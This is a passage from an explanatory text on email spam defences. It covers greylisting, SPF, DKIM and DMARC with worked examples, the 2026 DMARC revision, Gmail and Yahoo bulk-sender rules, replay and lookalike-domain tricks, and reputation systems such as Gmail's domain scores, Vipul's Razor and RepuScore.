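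Rand's answer to the new method was to require a login and limit how fast each customer could send. Port 25 blocking makes both measures more useful because it leaves home computers with few ways to send mail except through a server that can identify the sender's account. Hutzler (2007) warned in *Email Submission*, a statement of best practice for network operators, that such rules would not solve the spam problem on their own but would make it clearer who was accountable for a message.

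### Greylisting

Port 25 blocking needs the cooperation of the sender's provider, but a receiving server can use greylisting on its own. Harris (2003), in *The Next Step in the Spam Control War*, proposed that a server temporarily refuse mail from any unknown sender and accept it if the sender tries again later. The refusal is a temporary error, usually code 451, after which an ordinary mail server retries automatically.

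The greylisting server records the calling machine's IP address, the envelope sender and the recipient for each delivery attempt. It has all three after the RCPT TO command. OpenBSD's *Greylisting* gives typical settings of a 30-minute wait, a four-hour limit for retrying, and about 30 days afterwards in which mail is accepted without another wait.

Suppose that, with these settings, Smith's server at bar.com first tries to deliver a message to Jones at foo.com at 9:00. Foo.com has no record of this combination, so it stores one and replies 451. Smith's server tries again at 9:15, which is too early, and gets the same reply. At 9:45 it tries a third time and foo.com accepts the message. The message arrives 45 minutes late, but Smith's next message to Jones gets through at once. An infected computer that tried to deliver spam at 9:01 has moved on to other targets and does not try again, so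 foo.com deletes its record at 13:01.

Early spam software had little reason to retry a refused message. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012) explain in *Greylisting*, the technical standard for the method, that volume matters far more to a spammer than reliability, so after a refusal the program goes on to the next address. To get through, it would have to keep a list of failures and try again half an hour later from the same IP address, with the same envelope sender and recipient. A program that invented a new sender for each attempt would fail even if it retried, because the receiving server would treat each attempt as new.

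Harris announced greylisting as "over 97% effective" in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003), based on tests on a few mail servers with fewer than 100 users each. Independent measurements are scarce. Mori and colleagues studied two organisations that used greylisting, the University of Wisconsin and a company in Tokyo, and report that it stopped most spam. But they treated every sender that did not retry as a spammer, so they could not tell from their logs how much wanted mail was lost.

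The two Wisconsin studies give a rough estimate of how much spam greylisting stopped. One counted only messages that the university's content filter had scored, and found an average of 27 million spam messages a month between July 2007 and March 2008. The other also counted attempts that the greylist had turned away, and found 111 million in February 2008 and 137 million in March. If the counts are otherwise comparable, greylisting stopped at least three quarters of the spam. Infected home computers would then have sent more than the 54% of spam recorded at the university, because the greylist had already removed many of their messages.

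Spammers could adapt by writing software that retries, which Mori and colleagues already considered easy in 2009. Harris had expected this and argued that it would make blocklists work better. A machine that must keep the same address for half an hour and connect twice gives spamtraps time to record it, so a server that checks a blocklist on the second connection may find an entry that was missing on the first. Greylisting is well suited to the unlisted machines that Sinha and colleagues saw for only a second, because they either fail to deliver their spam or have to stay long enough for a list to catch them.

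The delay also burdens legitimate senders. Someone replying to Harris in the same 2003 discussion asked what would happen to a company such as AOL, with half a billion messages a day, if every recipient's server used greylisting. AOL would send about 5,800 messages a second, and if each one waited 30 minutes, the queue would hold more than ten million. This is the worst case, because greylisting delays only the first message between two people. Some first messages are urgent, though, and a password-reset link may expire before it arrives. A large provider may also retry from a different machine, and a strict greylist will then restart the wait.

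Shorter greylisting delays help, and Egressif's *Spam filtering*, a vendor's guide, says the standard recommends accepting retries from one minute to 24 hours after the first attempt. A one-minute wait still stops software that never retries, but it gives blocklists much less time to add an address.

A greylisting server must store a record for every unfamiliar sender, so an attacker can fill its database with invented senders. Mori and colleagues cite this risk as a reason many servers did not use greylisting.

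### Other signs of hurried software

Some servers pause for several seconds before sending their opening greeting. SMTP requires the client to wait for the greeting, but programs built to send quickly often transmit first, and the server can then disconnect them. Other servers check for malformed EHLO commands, such as those that give the receiving server's own name. Servers can also treat attempts to reach many invalid recipients, described earlier as a sign of address guessing, as evidence against a client.

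Servers also do a reverse DNS lookup to find the name that belongs to the connecting IP address. An address without a name probably belongs to a home computer, but honest administrators sometimes forget to set one. According to Mori and colleagues, filters count a missing name toward a message's spam score but never refuse mail for that alone.

An address's name can suggest that it belongs to a home connection, because providers often name these connections in sequence, with neighbouring names differing by a digit or two. The Wisconsin researchers' test looked for such sequences and for words such as "dsl" or "dhcp". The test recognised 93% of a million addresses already known to be dynamic. In the September 2007 mail, it found home computers that were missing from the range lists and had sent 16% of the spam.

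Greylisting and the delayed greeting work only against spam software that fails to wait or retry as a normal mail server would. When few servers checked for this, spammers had little reason to write software that did both. Each server that adopts the checks gives them more reason, and once someone has written such software, every spammer who obtains it benefits. These defences are therefore likely to become less effective as they spread. They still leave the spammer somewhat worse off, because a machine that has to wait sends fewer messages an hour and stays visible for longer. Port 25 blocking also stops viruses that wait and retry, forcing them to find another route.

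### People who run their own mail servers

Greylisting only delays mail from a home mail server, but port 25 blocking stops it. Haskins saw nothing wrong with running a home server if the owner took proper precautions, and preferred Comcast's selective approach to the blanket blocks that many providers had used for years. *Outgoing SMTP Servers* (Crocker, 2011) notes that the best-practice statement on submission requires providers to leave port 587 open but does not explicitly support blocking port 25, because that was controversial.

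Providers that block port 25 by default can make exceptions. M3AAWG recommends closing the port to all machines except those the provider explicitly permits, and Brazil's Ministry of Justice told consumer offices that it should stay open for customers with a legitimate need. Akagiri and colleagues advise people who run servers on dynamic addresses to get a fixed address.

Selective blocking does not affect most people who run home servers, but those it does affect may not learn why. In *Comcast and Port 25 Blocking*, Horne (2005) describes calling Comcast to ask for its rules after he lost access to the port. The representative said the company blocked outgoing mail when it suspected spamming or an infected machine, and promised to ask the "higher ups" for details. The port started working again shortly afterwards, and Horne concluded that an automated system made the decisions using criteria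 Comcast did not want to reveal.

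## Proving who sent a message with SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Blocklist operators keep records on IP addresses, which change hands and often serve many people at once. A domain name is more stable because its owner may keep it for years while changing machines and providers, so Kitterman expected domain scores to be more accurate than address scores. But SMTP let any machine use any domain name, so a spammer could have exploited a shop's good reputation by sending mail under its domain, and a burst of forged spam could have ruined that reputation.

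Receivers now use three checks to link a message to a domain. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) tests the address of the connecting machine, and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) tests a digital signature. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) compares the results with the From line the reader sees.

Suppose an online shop that owns the domain teapots.example emails a receipt to Jones at foo.com. The shop's mail server has the address 192.0.2.10.

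### SPF checks the sending machine

The shop publishes a DNS record that lists the machines allowed to send its mail:

```
teapots.example  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
```

After the version number, the record authorises one address. The ending "-all" means that no other address has permission.

The shop's server connects to foo.com and gives receipts@teapots.example as the envelope sender. Foo.com's server looks up the SPF record for teapots.example, finds the shop server's IP address there, and records a pass. An infected home computer that gives the same envelope sender fails the check because its IP address is not in the record. Foo.com can then refuse the message before receiving any of its text, so SPF can act as a connection-time filter.

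A less confident owner can end the record with "~all", which gives other machines a "softfail", meaning they are probably not authorised. The ending "?all" gives a neutral result, and a domain without a record gives "none". Under Kitterman's standard, each receiver decides what to do with these results.

SPF often fails when someone forwards mail. Suppose Jones gave the shop an old university address, jones@alumni.example, which forwards everything to foo.com. The university's server connects to foo.com from its own IP address but keeps the shop as the envelope sender. The shop never authorised that server, so the genuine receipt fails as the forgery did. The university can prevent this by using its own domain in the envelope sender address.

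SPF also doesn't check the From line. A spammer who owns bulk.example can authorise machines to send for it, put bulk.example on the envelope, and write the shop's address in the From line. The message passes SPF, and Jones sees the shop's address as the sender.

### DKIM signs the message

For DKIM, the shop creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the DNS. Before sending the receipt, the server computes a hash of the body, a short code that changes if the text changes. It then uses the private key to sign that hash together with selected header lines, and adds the result to the header:

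```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=teapots.example; s=may2026;
  h=from:to:subject:date; bh=(hash of the body); b=(signature)
```

The "d" field names the domain that takes responsibility for the message, and "h" lists the header lines that the signature covers. The "s" field, called the selector, identifies one of the domain's keys. A company can use selectors to give each office its own key, or to lend a key to an advertising firm for a limited time (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*).

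Foo.com's server fetches the public key from may2026._domainkey.teapots.example. It recomputes the hash of the body, compares it with the one in the header, and uses the public key to check the signature. If both checks succeed, someone with the shop's private key signed the message, and the signed parts have not changed since. No outside authority has to certify the key, because the receiver gets it directly from the shop's part of the DNS.

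The DKIM signature does not depend on which machine delivers the message, so the receipt that failed SPF after the university forwarded it still passes DKIM, as long as the university does not change the text.

Mailing lists often change the text. Suppose a shop employee writes to a list for tea lovers, whose software adds "[tea]" to the subject and an unsubscribe notice at the bottom. The text no longer matches the signature, so the check fails. foo.com cannot determine from the failure alone whether someone added a harmless notice or replaced a link with a fraudulent one.

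DKIM, like SPF, does not prevent a forged From address, because Crocker and colleagues allowed the signing domain to differ from every address in the message. A spammer can sign with bulk.example and still write the shop's address in the From line.

### DMARC compares the results with the From line

DMARC closes this gap by requiring alignment, meaning that at least one of the two checks must pass for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), defines two kinds of match. Strict alignment requires identical domains, while relaxed alignment requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so a pass for news.teapots.example counts for teapots.example. Nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient, but it lets anyone who gains control of a subdomain's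 DNS records send mail that passes as the parent domain.

The shop announces its policy in another DNS record:

```
_dmarc.teapots.example  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject;
  rua=mailto:reports@teapots.example"
```

The "p" field shows how the shop regards mail that fails. With "none", the shop expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it considers the mail suspicious, and a receiver would typically put it in the junk folder. With "reject", it considers every failure an unauthorised use of its name. The receiver makes the final decision.

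| Message with the shop's name in the From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt sent directly by the shop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Receipt forwarded unchanged by the university | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Employee's message, edited by a mailing list | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| Forgery with the shop's domain on the envelope, unsigned | Fail | No signature | Fail |
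| Forgery with bulk.example on the envelope and signature | Pass, for bulk.example | Pass, for bulk.example | Fail |

The forwarded receipt passes only because of its signature. Herr and Levine therefore forbid domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone. A signature won't help if foo.com refuses every message that fails SPF as soon as it receives the envelope sender, because the signature arrives later, in the header. DMARC reports also omit these refusals, because the receiver never receives the From line and so can't identify its domain.

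The "rua" field gives an address for these reports. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting* (Brotman, 2026) specifies their file format. A participating receiver should send a report at least once a day, showing which IP addresses sent mail in the shop's name and whether that mail passed each check. The reports expose forgers, but they may help the shop more by exposing its own mistakes, such as forgetting to authorise a newsletter company it hired. An owner can start with a policy of "none", fix the problems the reports reveal, and then move to a stricter policy. Owners can also request reports on individual failures, but most receivers refuse because these reports may reveal private mail.

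Mailing lists remain a problem. If the shop's policy is "reject" and foo.com follows it, foo.com refuses the employee's message to the tea list. The list software may then treat Jones's address as defunct and unsubscribe Jones, who did nothing wrong. Herr and Levine tell receivers not to refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy, and advise domains whose users write to mailing lists not to publish one. They also concede that few receivers make allowances for such mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

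List operators have adapted by changing the From line. Some put the list's address there, while others turn bob@example.com into an address such as bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. These messages pass DMARC, but the From line no longer gives the author's real address. Developers have spent a decade looking for a better solution. One attempt is Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which lets a forwarder record the results of the checks it made when the message arrived. According to Herr and Levine, no such method is in wide use, although Gmail's rules require ARC headers on forwarded and mailing-list messages.

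### What a pass is worth

A DMARC pass shows that the owner of teapots.example authorised the use of its name, but not that Jones wants the message or that the shop is honest. The promoters of SPF knew this early on. Wong (2005), then executive director of the SPF Council, wrote in a white paper: "All senders can authenticate themselves. Spammers will too." The paper included a chapter for spammers that advised them to buy their own domains and publish SPF records.

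Many did. In *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (2011), Mori, Takahashi and colleagues looked up SPF records for the sender domains of almost four million messages that one company network received in a month. A commercial content filter had already scored each message. The table omits about 63,000 messages that the researchers classed as neither spam nor legitimate.

| SPF result | Spam | Wanted mail | Spam as a share of the two |
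|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 174,380 | 1,073,666 | 14% |
| Neutral | 22,750 | 24,933 | 48% |
| Softfail | 108,517 | 156,097 | 41% |
| Fail | 85,152 | 24,574 | 78% |
| No valid record | 1,175,843 | 1,065,464 | 52% |
| All | 1,566,642 | 2,344,734 | 40% |

On these figures, SPF was a poor spam filter. A server that refused every message with a "fail" would have stopped 5% of the spam and lost 1% of the wanted mail. Spamhaus's combined list did far better in the 2008 blocklist study, though on a different network. A softfail was almost useless as evidence, because spam was about as common among softfail messages as in the mail as a whole. A pass was more informative, because the odds that a passing message was spam were about a quarter of the average, but one in seven was still spam.

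The network used greylisting, which had already turned away many infected computers. These computers often forge their sender addresses, so a server without greylisting would probably have seen many more fail results. The content filter also made some mistakes, and far more domains may publish records now than in 2011.

Spammers also published SPF records. Of about 66,000 domains on a Spamhaus list of domains found in spam, 37% had an SPF record, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some of the spam domains authorised every address on the internet, so any infected computer could pass the check. Others listed a few dedicated servers, and a third group included the servers of companies such as Google, apparently to look respectable.

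Mori and colleagues checked blocklists for the individual IP addresses that spam domains had authorised in their SPF records, and found fewer than 5% of them listed. They suggested that once a receiver knows a domain sends spam, it can treat the addresses in that domain's SPF record as suspicious. A receiver would have to do this carefully, because a spammer could get Google's servers blocked by listing them in its own record.

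Authentication is useful mainly because it lets receivers keep a record of a sender's behaviour under a name that others cannot easily impersonate. Suppose the shop has sent foo.com's users 100,000 receipts and almost nobody has complained. When the shop moves to a new server with an unfamiliar IP address, foo.com can still recognise its mail and take that history into account. A spammer who forges the shop's name fails the check, and Herr and Levine say that such failures should not count against the shop. Complaints about mail from bulk.example likewise count against that domain, although its owner can buy another. Authentication therefore does little until a receiver combines it with a reputation score, which large providers compute mainly from their users' reports.

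Wong expected this combination to replace content filtering, which the white paper described as "reaching the end of the road". Mail from authenticated senders with good reputations would skip the content filters, and servers would eventually refuse everything else. This did not happen. More than twenty years later, Herr and Levine still list content filtering among the evidence a receiver can weigh when a message fails DMARC. This is evidence against the claim that sender identity made content filters unnecessary.

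### The 2026 revision

The first DMARC specification appeared in 2015 as an informational document, outside the standards process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Three documents replaced it in May 2026. RFC 9989 covers the protocol, RFC 9990 covers the daily reports, and RFC 9991 covers the reports on individual failures. The RFC Editor (2026), which publishes these documents, announced RFC 9989 as a Proposed Standard, the first step on the IETF's standards track.

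The largest technical change is to relaxed alignment. A receiver has to determine that news.teapots.example and teapots.example have the same owner, whereas two names ending in .co.uk usually do not. Receivers used to consult the Public Suffix List, a manually maintained list of endings under which unrelated people can register names, but not all of them had an up-to-date copy.

Under the new rules, the receiver searches the DNS instead. For mail from news.teapots.example, it looks for a DMARC record at _dmarc.news.teapots.example, then _dmarc.teapots.example, then _dmarc.example. Usually, the shortest name with a record is the organisation's domain, here teapots.example. The standard limits the number of lookups so that an attacker cannot overload a receiver by sending mail from very long domain names. Until everyone has switched, old and new systems may reach different results for the same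 message.

The revision also removes the "pct" field, which let an owner request the stricter policy for only a percentage of failing messages. Receivers applied it inaccurately unless the value was 0 or 100. Owners can now set "t=y" to mark a policy as a test, which asks receivers to apply the next milder policy. A new "np" field sets a policy for subdomains that do not exist, so the shop can ask receivers to reject mail from an invented name such as invoices.teapots.example.

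The working group also discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but could not agree. Many domain owners authorise very large address ranges, and anyone able to send from one of those addresses may get a pass the owner never intended. For now, the standard recommends that domain owners use both SPF and DKIM and review their SPF records.

Misle (2026) writes in *DMARCbis is now an IETF Proposed Standard*, a post on the blog of the email security company Red Sift, that correctly configured domains need no immediate changes. The standard does not require anyone to use DMARC, and most of the pressure to use it has come from the large mailbox providers.

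### The bulk-sender rules

Since 1 February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required all senders to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Those sending more than 5,000 messages a day must use both, publish a DMARC record, and align the domain in the From line with the domain authenticated by SPF or DKIM. Marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscription. Google also requires an encrypted connection and a sending IP address whose reverse DNS name points back to it. Gmail can now refuse mail if that name is missing, whereas filters used to count its absence only toward a spam score.

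According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a shop that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain in one day is a bulk sender, because both belong to the same primary domain. It keeps that status permanently.

The rules also limit complaints. Google calculates each sender's user-reported spam rate daily and tells senders to keep it below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages, those limits correspond to 5 and 15 reports. As the rate rises above 0.1%, a bulk sender's mail becomes less likely to reach the inbox. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

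I think the complaint limit matters more against spammers than the authentication rules do. A spammer can create the necessary DNS records for a new domain and comply from the first day. Google even accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so senders need not ask for forged mail to be blocked. But recipients can still report the spammer's messages as spam. Authentication makes those reports more useful, because Google can be more confident about which domain sent the messages.

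Yahoo introduced similar rules in February 2024. GMass, a company that sells email marketing software, lists the same 0.3% complaint limit but notes that Yahoo applies its rules to "a significant volume of mail" and sets no specific number. Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a compliance checklist for senders.

Google tightened enforcement in stages. When mail breaks a rule, Google's servers can slow it down with a temporary error or refuse it with a permanent one. For example, code 4.7.27 means Gmail has limited a sender's rate because a message did not pass SPF, and 5.7.27 means it has blocked the message for the same reason. In November 2025 Google began to step up its use of both kinds of error.

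Google's guidance gives no figures for how many senders comply or how much spam the rules have stopped. Unauthenticated mail could fall only because legitimate companies and spammers had both set up their records, so a fall would not show that the rules had stopped spam. Better evidence would be a fall in spam reaching inboxes, compared with a provider that did not adopt the rules.

### Lookalike names and replayed signatures

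A spammer who cannot use the shop's domain can register a similar one, such as teap0ts.example, with a zero in place of the "o". The spammer owns this domain and can authenticate its mail, so the mail passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Spammers can also send from an unrelated domain they control and put the shop's name in the display name, the text that appears beside the address. A message from "Teapots Customer Service" at bulk.example passes all three checks too, and a reader whose mail program hides the address will see only the shop's name.

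Herr and Levine exclude both tricks from DMARC's scope, which is limited to forgery of the exact domain. Google's guidelines forbid misleading display names, but enforcing that rule means judging what the words would lead a reader to believe, which is closer to content filtering than to checking a signature.

In a replay attack, a spammer reuses a genuine DKIM signature. Suppose a spammer opens an account with a respected mail provider and sends one advertisement to another mailbox they control. The provider signs the message, as it does its other customers' mail. The spammer then sends unaltered copies of the signed message from other machines to a million people.

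Every copy has a valid DKIM signature, because the signature covers the text and selected header lines but not the recipients on the envelope. The From line names the spammer's account at the provider, so the signature is aligned and DMARC passes too. The copies benefit from the provider's good reputation but don't count toward the account's sending limit, because the provider handled only one message.

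Crocker and colleagues list replay among DKIM's security risks. Replay is hard to prevent because it relies on the same property that lets a forwarded receipt pass. A receiver could treat a signature that arrives thousands of times as suspicious, but a mailing list that leaves its messages unaltered produces the same pattern. The provider can put an expiry time in its signatures, but a spammer with enough machines may finish sending before they expire. A signature that also covered the envelope recipient would stop simple replay, but it would fail on forwarded mail unless each forwarder added its own signature. DKIM2, the planned successor to DKIM, was still a draft in May 2026, according to Misle.

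## Reputation scores built from user reports

A large webmail company can score the domains that authentication identifies by using reports from its own users, who click "report spam" on unwanted messages in the inbox and "not spam" on wanted ones in the junk folder. By 2009 most large providers were scoring senders on their past behaviour, according to a press release from MAAWG (2009), now called M3AAWG.

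### How Gmail scored a domain

Hearn recalled that Gmail's first release used SpamAssassin, but that Google soon judged it inadequate and built its own filter. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how that filter scored the domains that sent mail to Gmail.

The filter first had to identify the domain. It accepted an SPF pass or a valid signature under DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM. Few domains used either in 2006, so Gmail also guessed which machines a domain would have authorised if it had published an SPF record. For example, a machine was a plausible match if its address was close to that of the domain's mail server. Metro (2007) reports in *Gmail's spam filtering*, a mailing-list summary of Taylor's paper, that these methods identified the domain behind 74% of the wanted mail and about 40% of the spam.

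For each identified domain, Gmail counted the messages its filter had judged to be spam, the messages it had judged to be wanted, and users' clicks on the "report spam" and "not spam" buttons. From these counts it computed a score between 0, for a domain that sends only spam, and 100, for one that sends none. According to Hearn, the score was a moving average, so old mail gradually stopped mattering, and a click counted for much more than an automatic verdict.

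The following formula is an illustration and not Taylor's own, but it uses the same four counts:

```
score = 100 × (G + 50g) / (G + S + 50(g + s))

G, S = messages the filter judged wanted, or spam
g, s = clicks on "not spam", or on "report spam"
```

This example uses an invented weight of 50 for each "not spam" report. Suppose the online shop teapots.example holds its first sale and emails 1,000 customers. Because many earlier emails about sales were fraudulent, the filter wrongly puts 500 of the messages in the junk folder, which gives the shop a score of 50. If 40 of those 500 customers, or 8%, then look for the message and click "not spam", the score rises to 100 × (500 + 2,000) / (1,000 + 2,000), or 83.

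User reports can also expose spam that the filter missed. If bulk.example sends 1,000 messages and the filter accepts 900 of them, the domain starts with a score of 100 × 900 / 1,000, or 90. If 60 people then click "report spam", their reports add 3,000 to the denominator, and the score falls to 100 × 900 / (1,000 + 3,000), or 22.5.

Gmail compared the score with two thresholds, for which Metro gives 5 and 80 as examples. Mail from a domain below the lower threshold went to the junk folder, mail from a domain above the upper one went to the inbox, and a statistical filter judged the rest. With these thresholds, the shop's next message would go straight to the inbox, and the statistical filter would examine the next one from bulk.example.

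Most domains were easy to classify because, as Metro reports, they scored either below 5 or above 80. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's finding that eBay's signed mail scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to accept it automatically. Buchheit, who created Gmail, was objecting to a plan by five American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, and argued that a company with a good record could have reliable delivery for free.

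Taylor was confident that domains with scores near zero were spammers, because users who disagreed would have clicked "not spam" and raised the score. This argument assumes that people look in their junk folders, but in a later Google paper, *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen concede that many users hardly ever do. Once a domain falls below the lower threshold, Gmail automatically labels its mail as spam. If those labels feed back into the score, only "not spam" clicks can raise it again. A small legitimate sender whose readers never check the junk folder could then stay below the threshold indefinitely, and its data would look the same as a spammer's.

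The domain score also left other defences to handle the roughly 60% of spam that had no identifiable domain. Metro found it odd that the paper did not explain how Gmail handled such mail. Taylor and colleagues later wrote that Google also scored IP addresses, which would cover some of it. The 2006 system therefore only partly supports the view that controls on senders contained spam. Gmail could use the scores to classify clear cases with little computation, but the scores were based partly on the results of a filter that analysed the text, and mail from senders with middling scores went to a statistical filter.

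A mistake by the domain's owner can also make a score wrong. Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, investigated why a client's legitimate mail was going to Gmail's spam folder. The client had meant to authorise a block of eight IP addresses in its SPF record but had typed "/8" instead of "/29", which authorised all 16,777,216 addresses beginning with 69. Snowshoe spammers were using some of those addresses to send mail in the client's name. Their mail passed SPF, and Gmail counted it against the client's reputation.

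### Scores for links and other features

Hearn's 2014 account is the main source for what Gmail did next. It is one former engineer's recollection of work he was proud of, and Google has published little that would let outsiders check the details.

According to Hearn, Google extended reputation scores beyond sending domains to many other features of a message, including the domains in its clickable links. Google kept other features secret so that spammers would not know what to change. If a new message came from an unknown machine but linked to a shop that users had reported many times, the link alone could be enough to classify the message as spam.

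Scores also spread between features that appeared together. Suppose a spammer has three infected computers, A, B and C, and two web addresses for the same shop. Users report messages from A that link to the first address, so A and that address both get bad scores. The spammer then advertises the same address from B, which has no record, and B gets a bad score from it. When B starts to advertise the second address, that address gets a bad score from B. C now has no usable web address to advertise, although nobody has reported anything it sent.

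To escape a bad reputation, a spammer has to replace every scored feature at the same time. Hearn thought this was especially hard with a botnet, because the spammer has little precise control over the infected machines. If the spammer overlooks one feature, it links the new campaign to the old one, and the spammer loses all the addresses and domains bought for the new campaign.

Scoring links does not fit neatly into a division between controls on senders and filters that read content. A provider has to read the message to score its links, but a link has to work, so it is much harder to disguise than the wording. Hearn's system judged content by the parts spammers had to pay for and ignored much of what they could easily rewrite.

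Spreading scores works less well for features that honest people share. A bad link, for example, should not ruin the score of a large webmail company's server. Spammers can also try to exploit other senders' good scores. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained several versions of the same attachment part, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer filled an invisible first part with the names of reputable domains, hoping that the filter would count them in the message's favour. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, says that Gmail combined the reputation system with learned classifiers and other methods so that a spammer would have to get past all of them at once.

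The scores also had to change quickly. Hearn explained that Gmail had to let through mail from senders with no record, since otherwise it could never learn whether users wanted it. Every new domain or address therefore gave a spammer some time before its score fell. Google first recalculated scores in batches, which took hours, and later built a system that updated them continuously across data centres around the world.

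If a spammer can deliver 100,000 messages a minute, a new domain can be used to deliver 18 million messages when scores take three hours to change, but only 300,000 when they take three minutes. The faster change makes the domain's cost per delivered message sixty times as high. Hearn considered even three minutes too slow.

Relying on user reports can cause delay because few people report spam. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) reports that only 6% of Yahoo Mail users ever marked a message as spam. Hearn wrote that Gmail got most of its "not spam" evidence from messages that people left unmarked. Taylor and colleagues recognized that treating every unmarked message as wanted could lead a filter to misclassify new spam, so Google's engineers used rules of thumb to choose which unmarked messages to trust. The scarcity of reports also helps explain why Google's complaint limits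 for bulk senders are fractions of 1%.

Blocklist operators had argued with bulk mailers over what counts as spam, and Hearn believed that letting user reports decide ended those arguments. But Taylor and colleagues note that some users want a given newsletter and others don't, so no single score for its sender can be right for everyone. According to Metro, Gmail partly avoided this problem by letting a user's own clicks on a sender override the general score for that user.

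### Sharing reports between organisations

Blocklists let organisations warn one another about machines that send spam. The programmer Vipul Ved Prakash built Vipul's Razor to let people warn one another about individual spam messages. In *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash*, Haskins (2005) explains how it works.

When a Razor user reports a message, the software computes a set of fingerprints, which are short codes derived from the text. It sends these to a central server, which adds them to a catalogue of known spam if enough trusted people agree. Other users' mail programs compute the fingerprints of each arriving message and look for them in the catalogue. Spammers vary their text on purpose, so the fingerprints are designed to survive small changes, unlike an ordinary hash such as DKIM's. A system that takes several fingerprints of each message is harder to evade than one that takes a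 single fingerprint.

The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, a network similar to Razor, only counts how many copies of a message its members have received. The count shows whether a message is bulk mail, but it can't distinguish spam from a popular newsletter. Razor relies on people to report whether a message is spam, so it needs a way to determine whose reports to trust.

Each fingerprint in Razor has a confidence value from −100 for legitimate mail to 100 for spam. Trusted users raise the value by reporting a message as spam and lower it by marking the message as not spam. When trusted reporters reach a consensus, the system gives a trust point to some of those who agreed and takes points from some who did not. At first, the only trusted reporters were Prakash, some early users and staff at Cloudmark, the company Prakash co-founded in 2001 to sell filters based on the same network. Newcomers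 earned trust by agreeing with people who were already trusted.

Cloudmark's founder, Prakash, reported that Razor was about 90% accurate and that the company's commercial program, which used additional kinds of fingerprint, was at least 98% accurate. By 2005, over a million people were reporting spam to the network.

Razor's designers did not publish the details of its trust calculation, but *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a similar system in full. Each user has a trust level *T* between 0 and 1. When the system rewards an early and correct spam report, *T* rises to *T* + α(1 − *T*). When a user reports "not spam" for a message the community has identified as spam, *T* falls to *T* − β*T*. The system rewards a user at most once per period, such as a day, but penalizes every wrong "not spam" report.

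Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.5, and the system counts reports only from users with a trust level above 0.5. A new user who earns a reward every day reaches 0.10 on the first day, 0.19 on the second and 0.52 on the seventh, when their reports start to count. One false "not spam" report then cuts the level to 0.26, and it takes four more days of rewards to pass 0.5 again.

The system labels a message as spam once the trust levels of the people who reported it add up to a second threshold. If that threshold is 100, someone who wants to get a rival's newsletter blocked needs about 200 accounts that have only just become trusted. Raising the number of days or accounts an attacker needs also makes honest newcomers wait longer before their reports count. A spammer always knows about their own new campaign first and could build up trust by reporting it, so Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random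 selection of the early reporters.

Providers give more weight to reports from users with good records so that they can act quickly. A few such reports may be enough to stop a spam campaign early, whereas a provider that waits for a large number of complaints will act only after the campaign has reached most of its targets.

Razor and Zheleva's system both decide whether to block a message by its content, and they resist manipulation by keeping records on the users who report messages. Prakash also expected content to remain important for judging senders. Prakash thought that when spammers hijack the servers of a company with a good reputation, the only way to tell which messages to stop would be by their content.

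*RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed that organisations score the domains that send them mail and report the scores to a central authority, which would combine them. Each organisation would get one vote, however many mail servers it runs. An organisation that starts receiving mail from an unfamiliar domain could then look up a score based on other organisations' experience with it.

Each organisation calculates a domain's new score as α times the old score plus (1 − α) times the share of its latest mail that was good. α determines how long past behaviour affects the score. Suppose a domain with a score of 0.7 starts to send 95% spam. With α at 0.9, its score after one period is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.64, which barely affects the spammer. With α at 0.1, the score drops to 0.12 in the same period, but a spammer could rebuild it just as fast. Singaraju and Kang therefore changed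 the rule so that scores rise slowly and fall quickly. Spamhaus tells marketers that real reputation systems are designed to work the same way.

From experience with a working version, Singaraju, Moss and Kang (2008) found that changes in mail volume could hide a sender's real behaviour. A domain might send 100 good messages a day for nine days and 10,000 spam messages on the tenth. If each day counted equally, the domain would score 90% good, although 92% of its mail was spam. The researchers therefore added volume to the calculation.

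Singaraju (2009) reports in *Towards sender accountability on email infrastructure using sender identity and reputation management* that RepuScore classified mail with 97.8% accuracy in a trial at three organisations. Three organisations are too few to show whether strangers would report honestly, which is the hard part of sharing scores.

A provider whose own customers send spam often doesn't find out, because the complaints go to the recipients' providers. Taylor and colleagues noted that this made outgoing mail harder to score than incoming mail. In a complaint feedback loop, the receiving provider passes complaints back to the sender or the sender's provider. An honest company can then remove the people who complained from its mailing list, and a webmail provider can find the account responsible.

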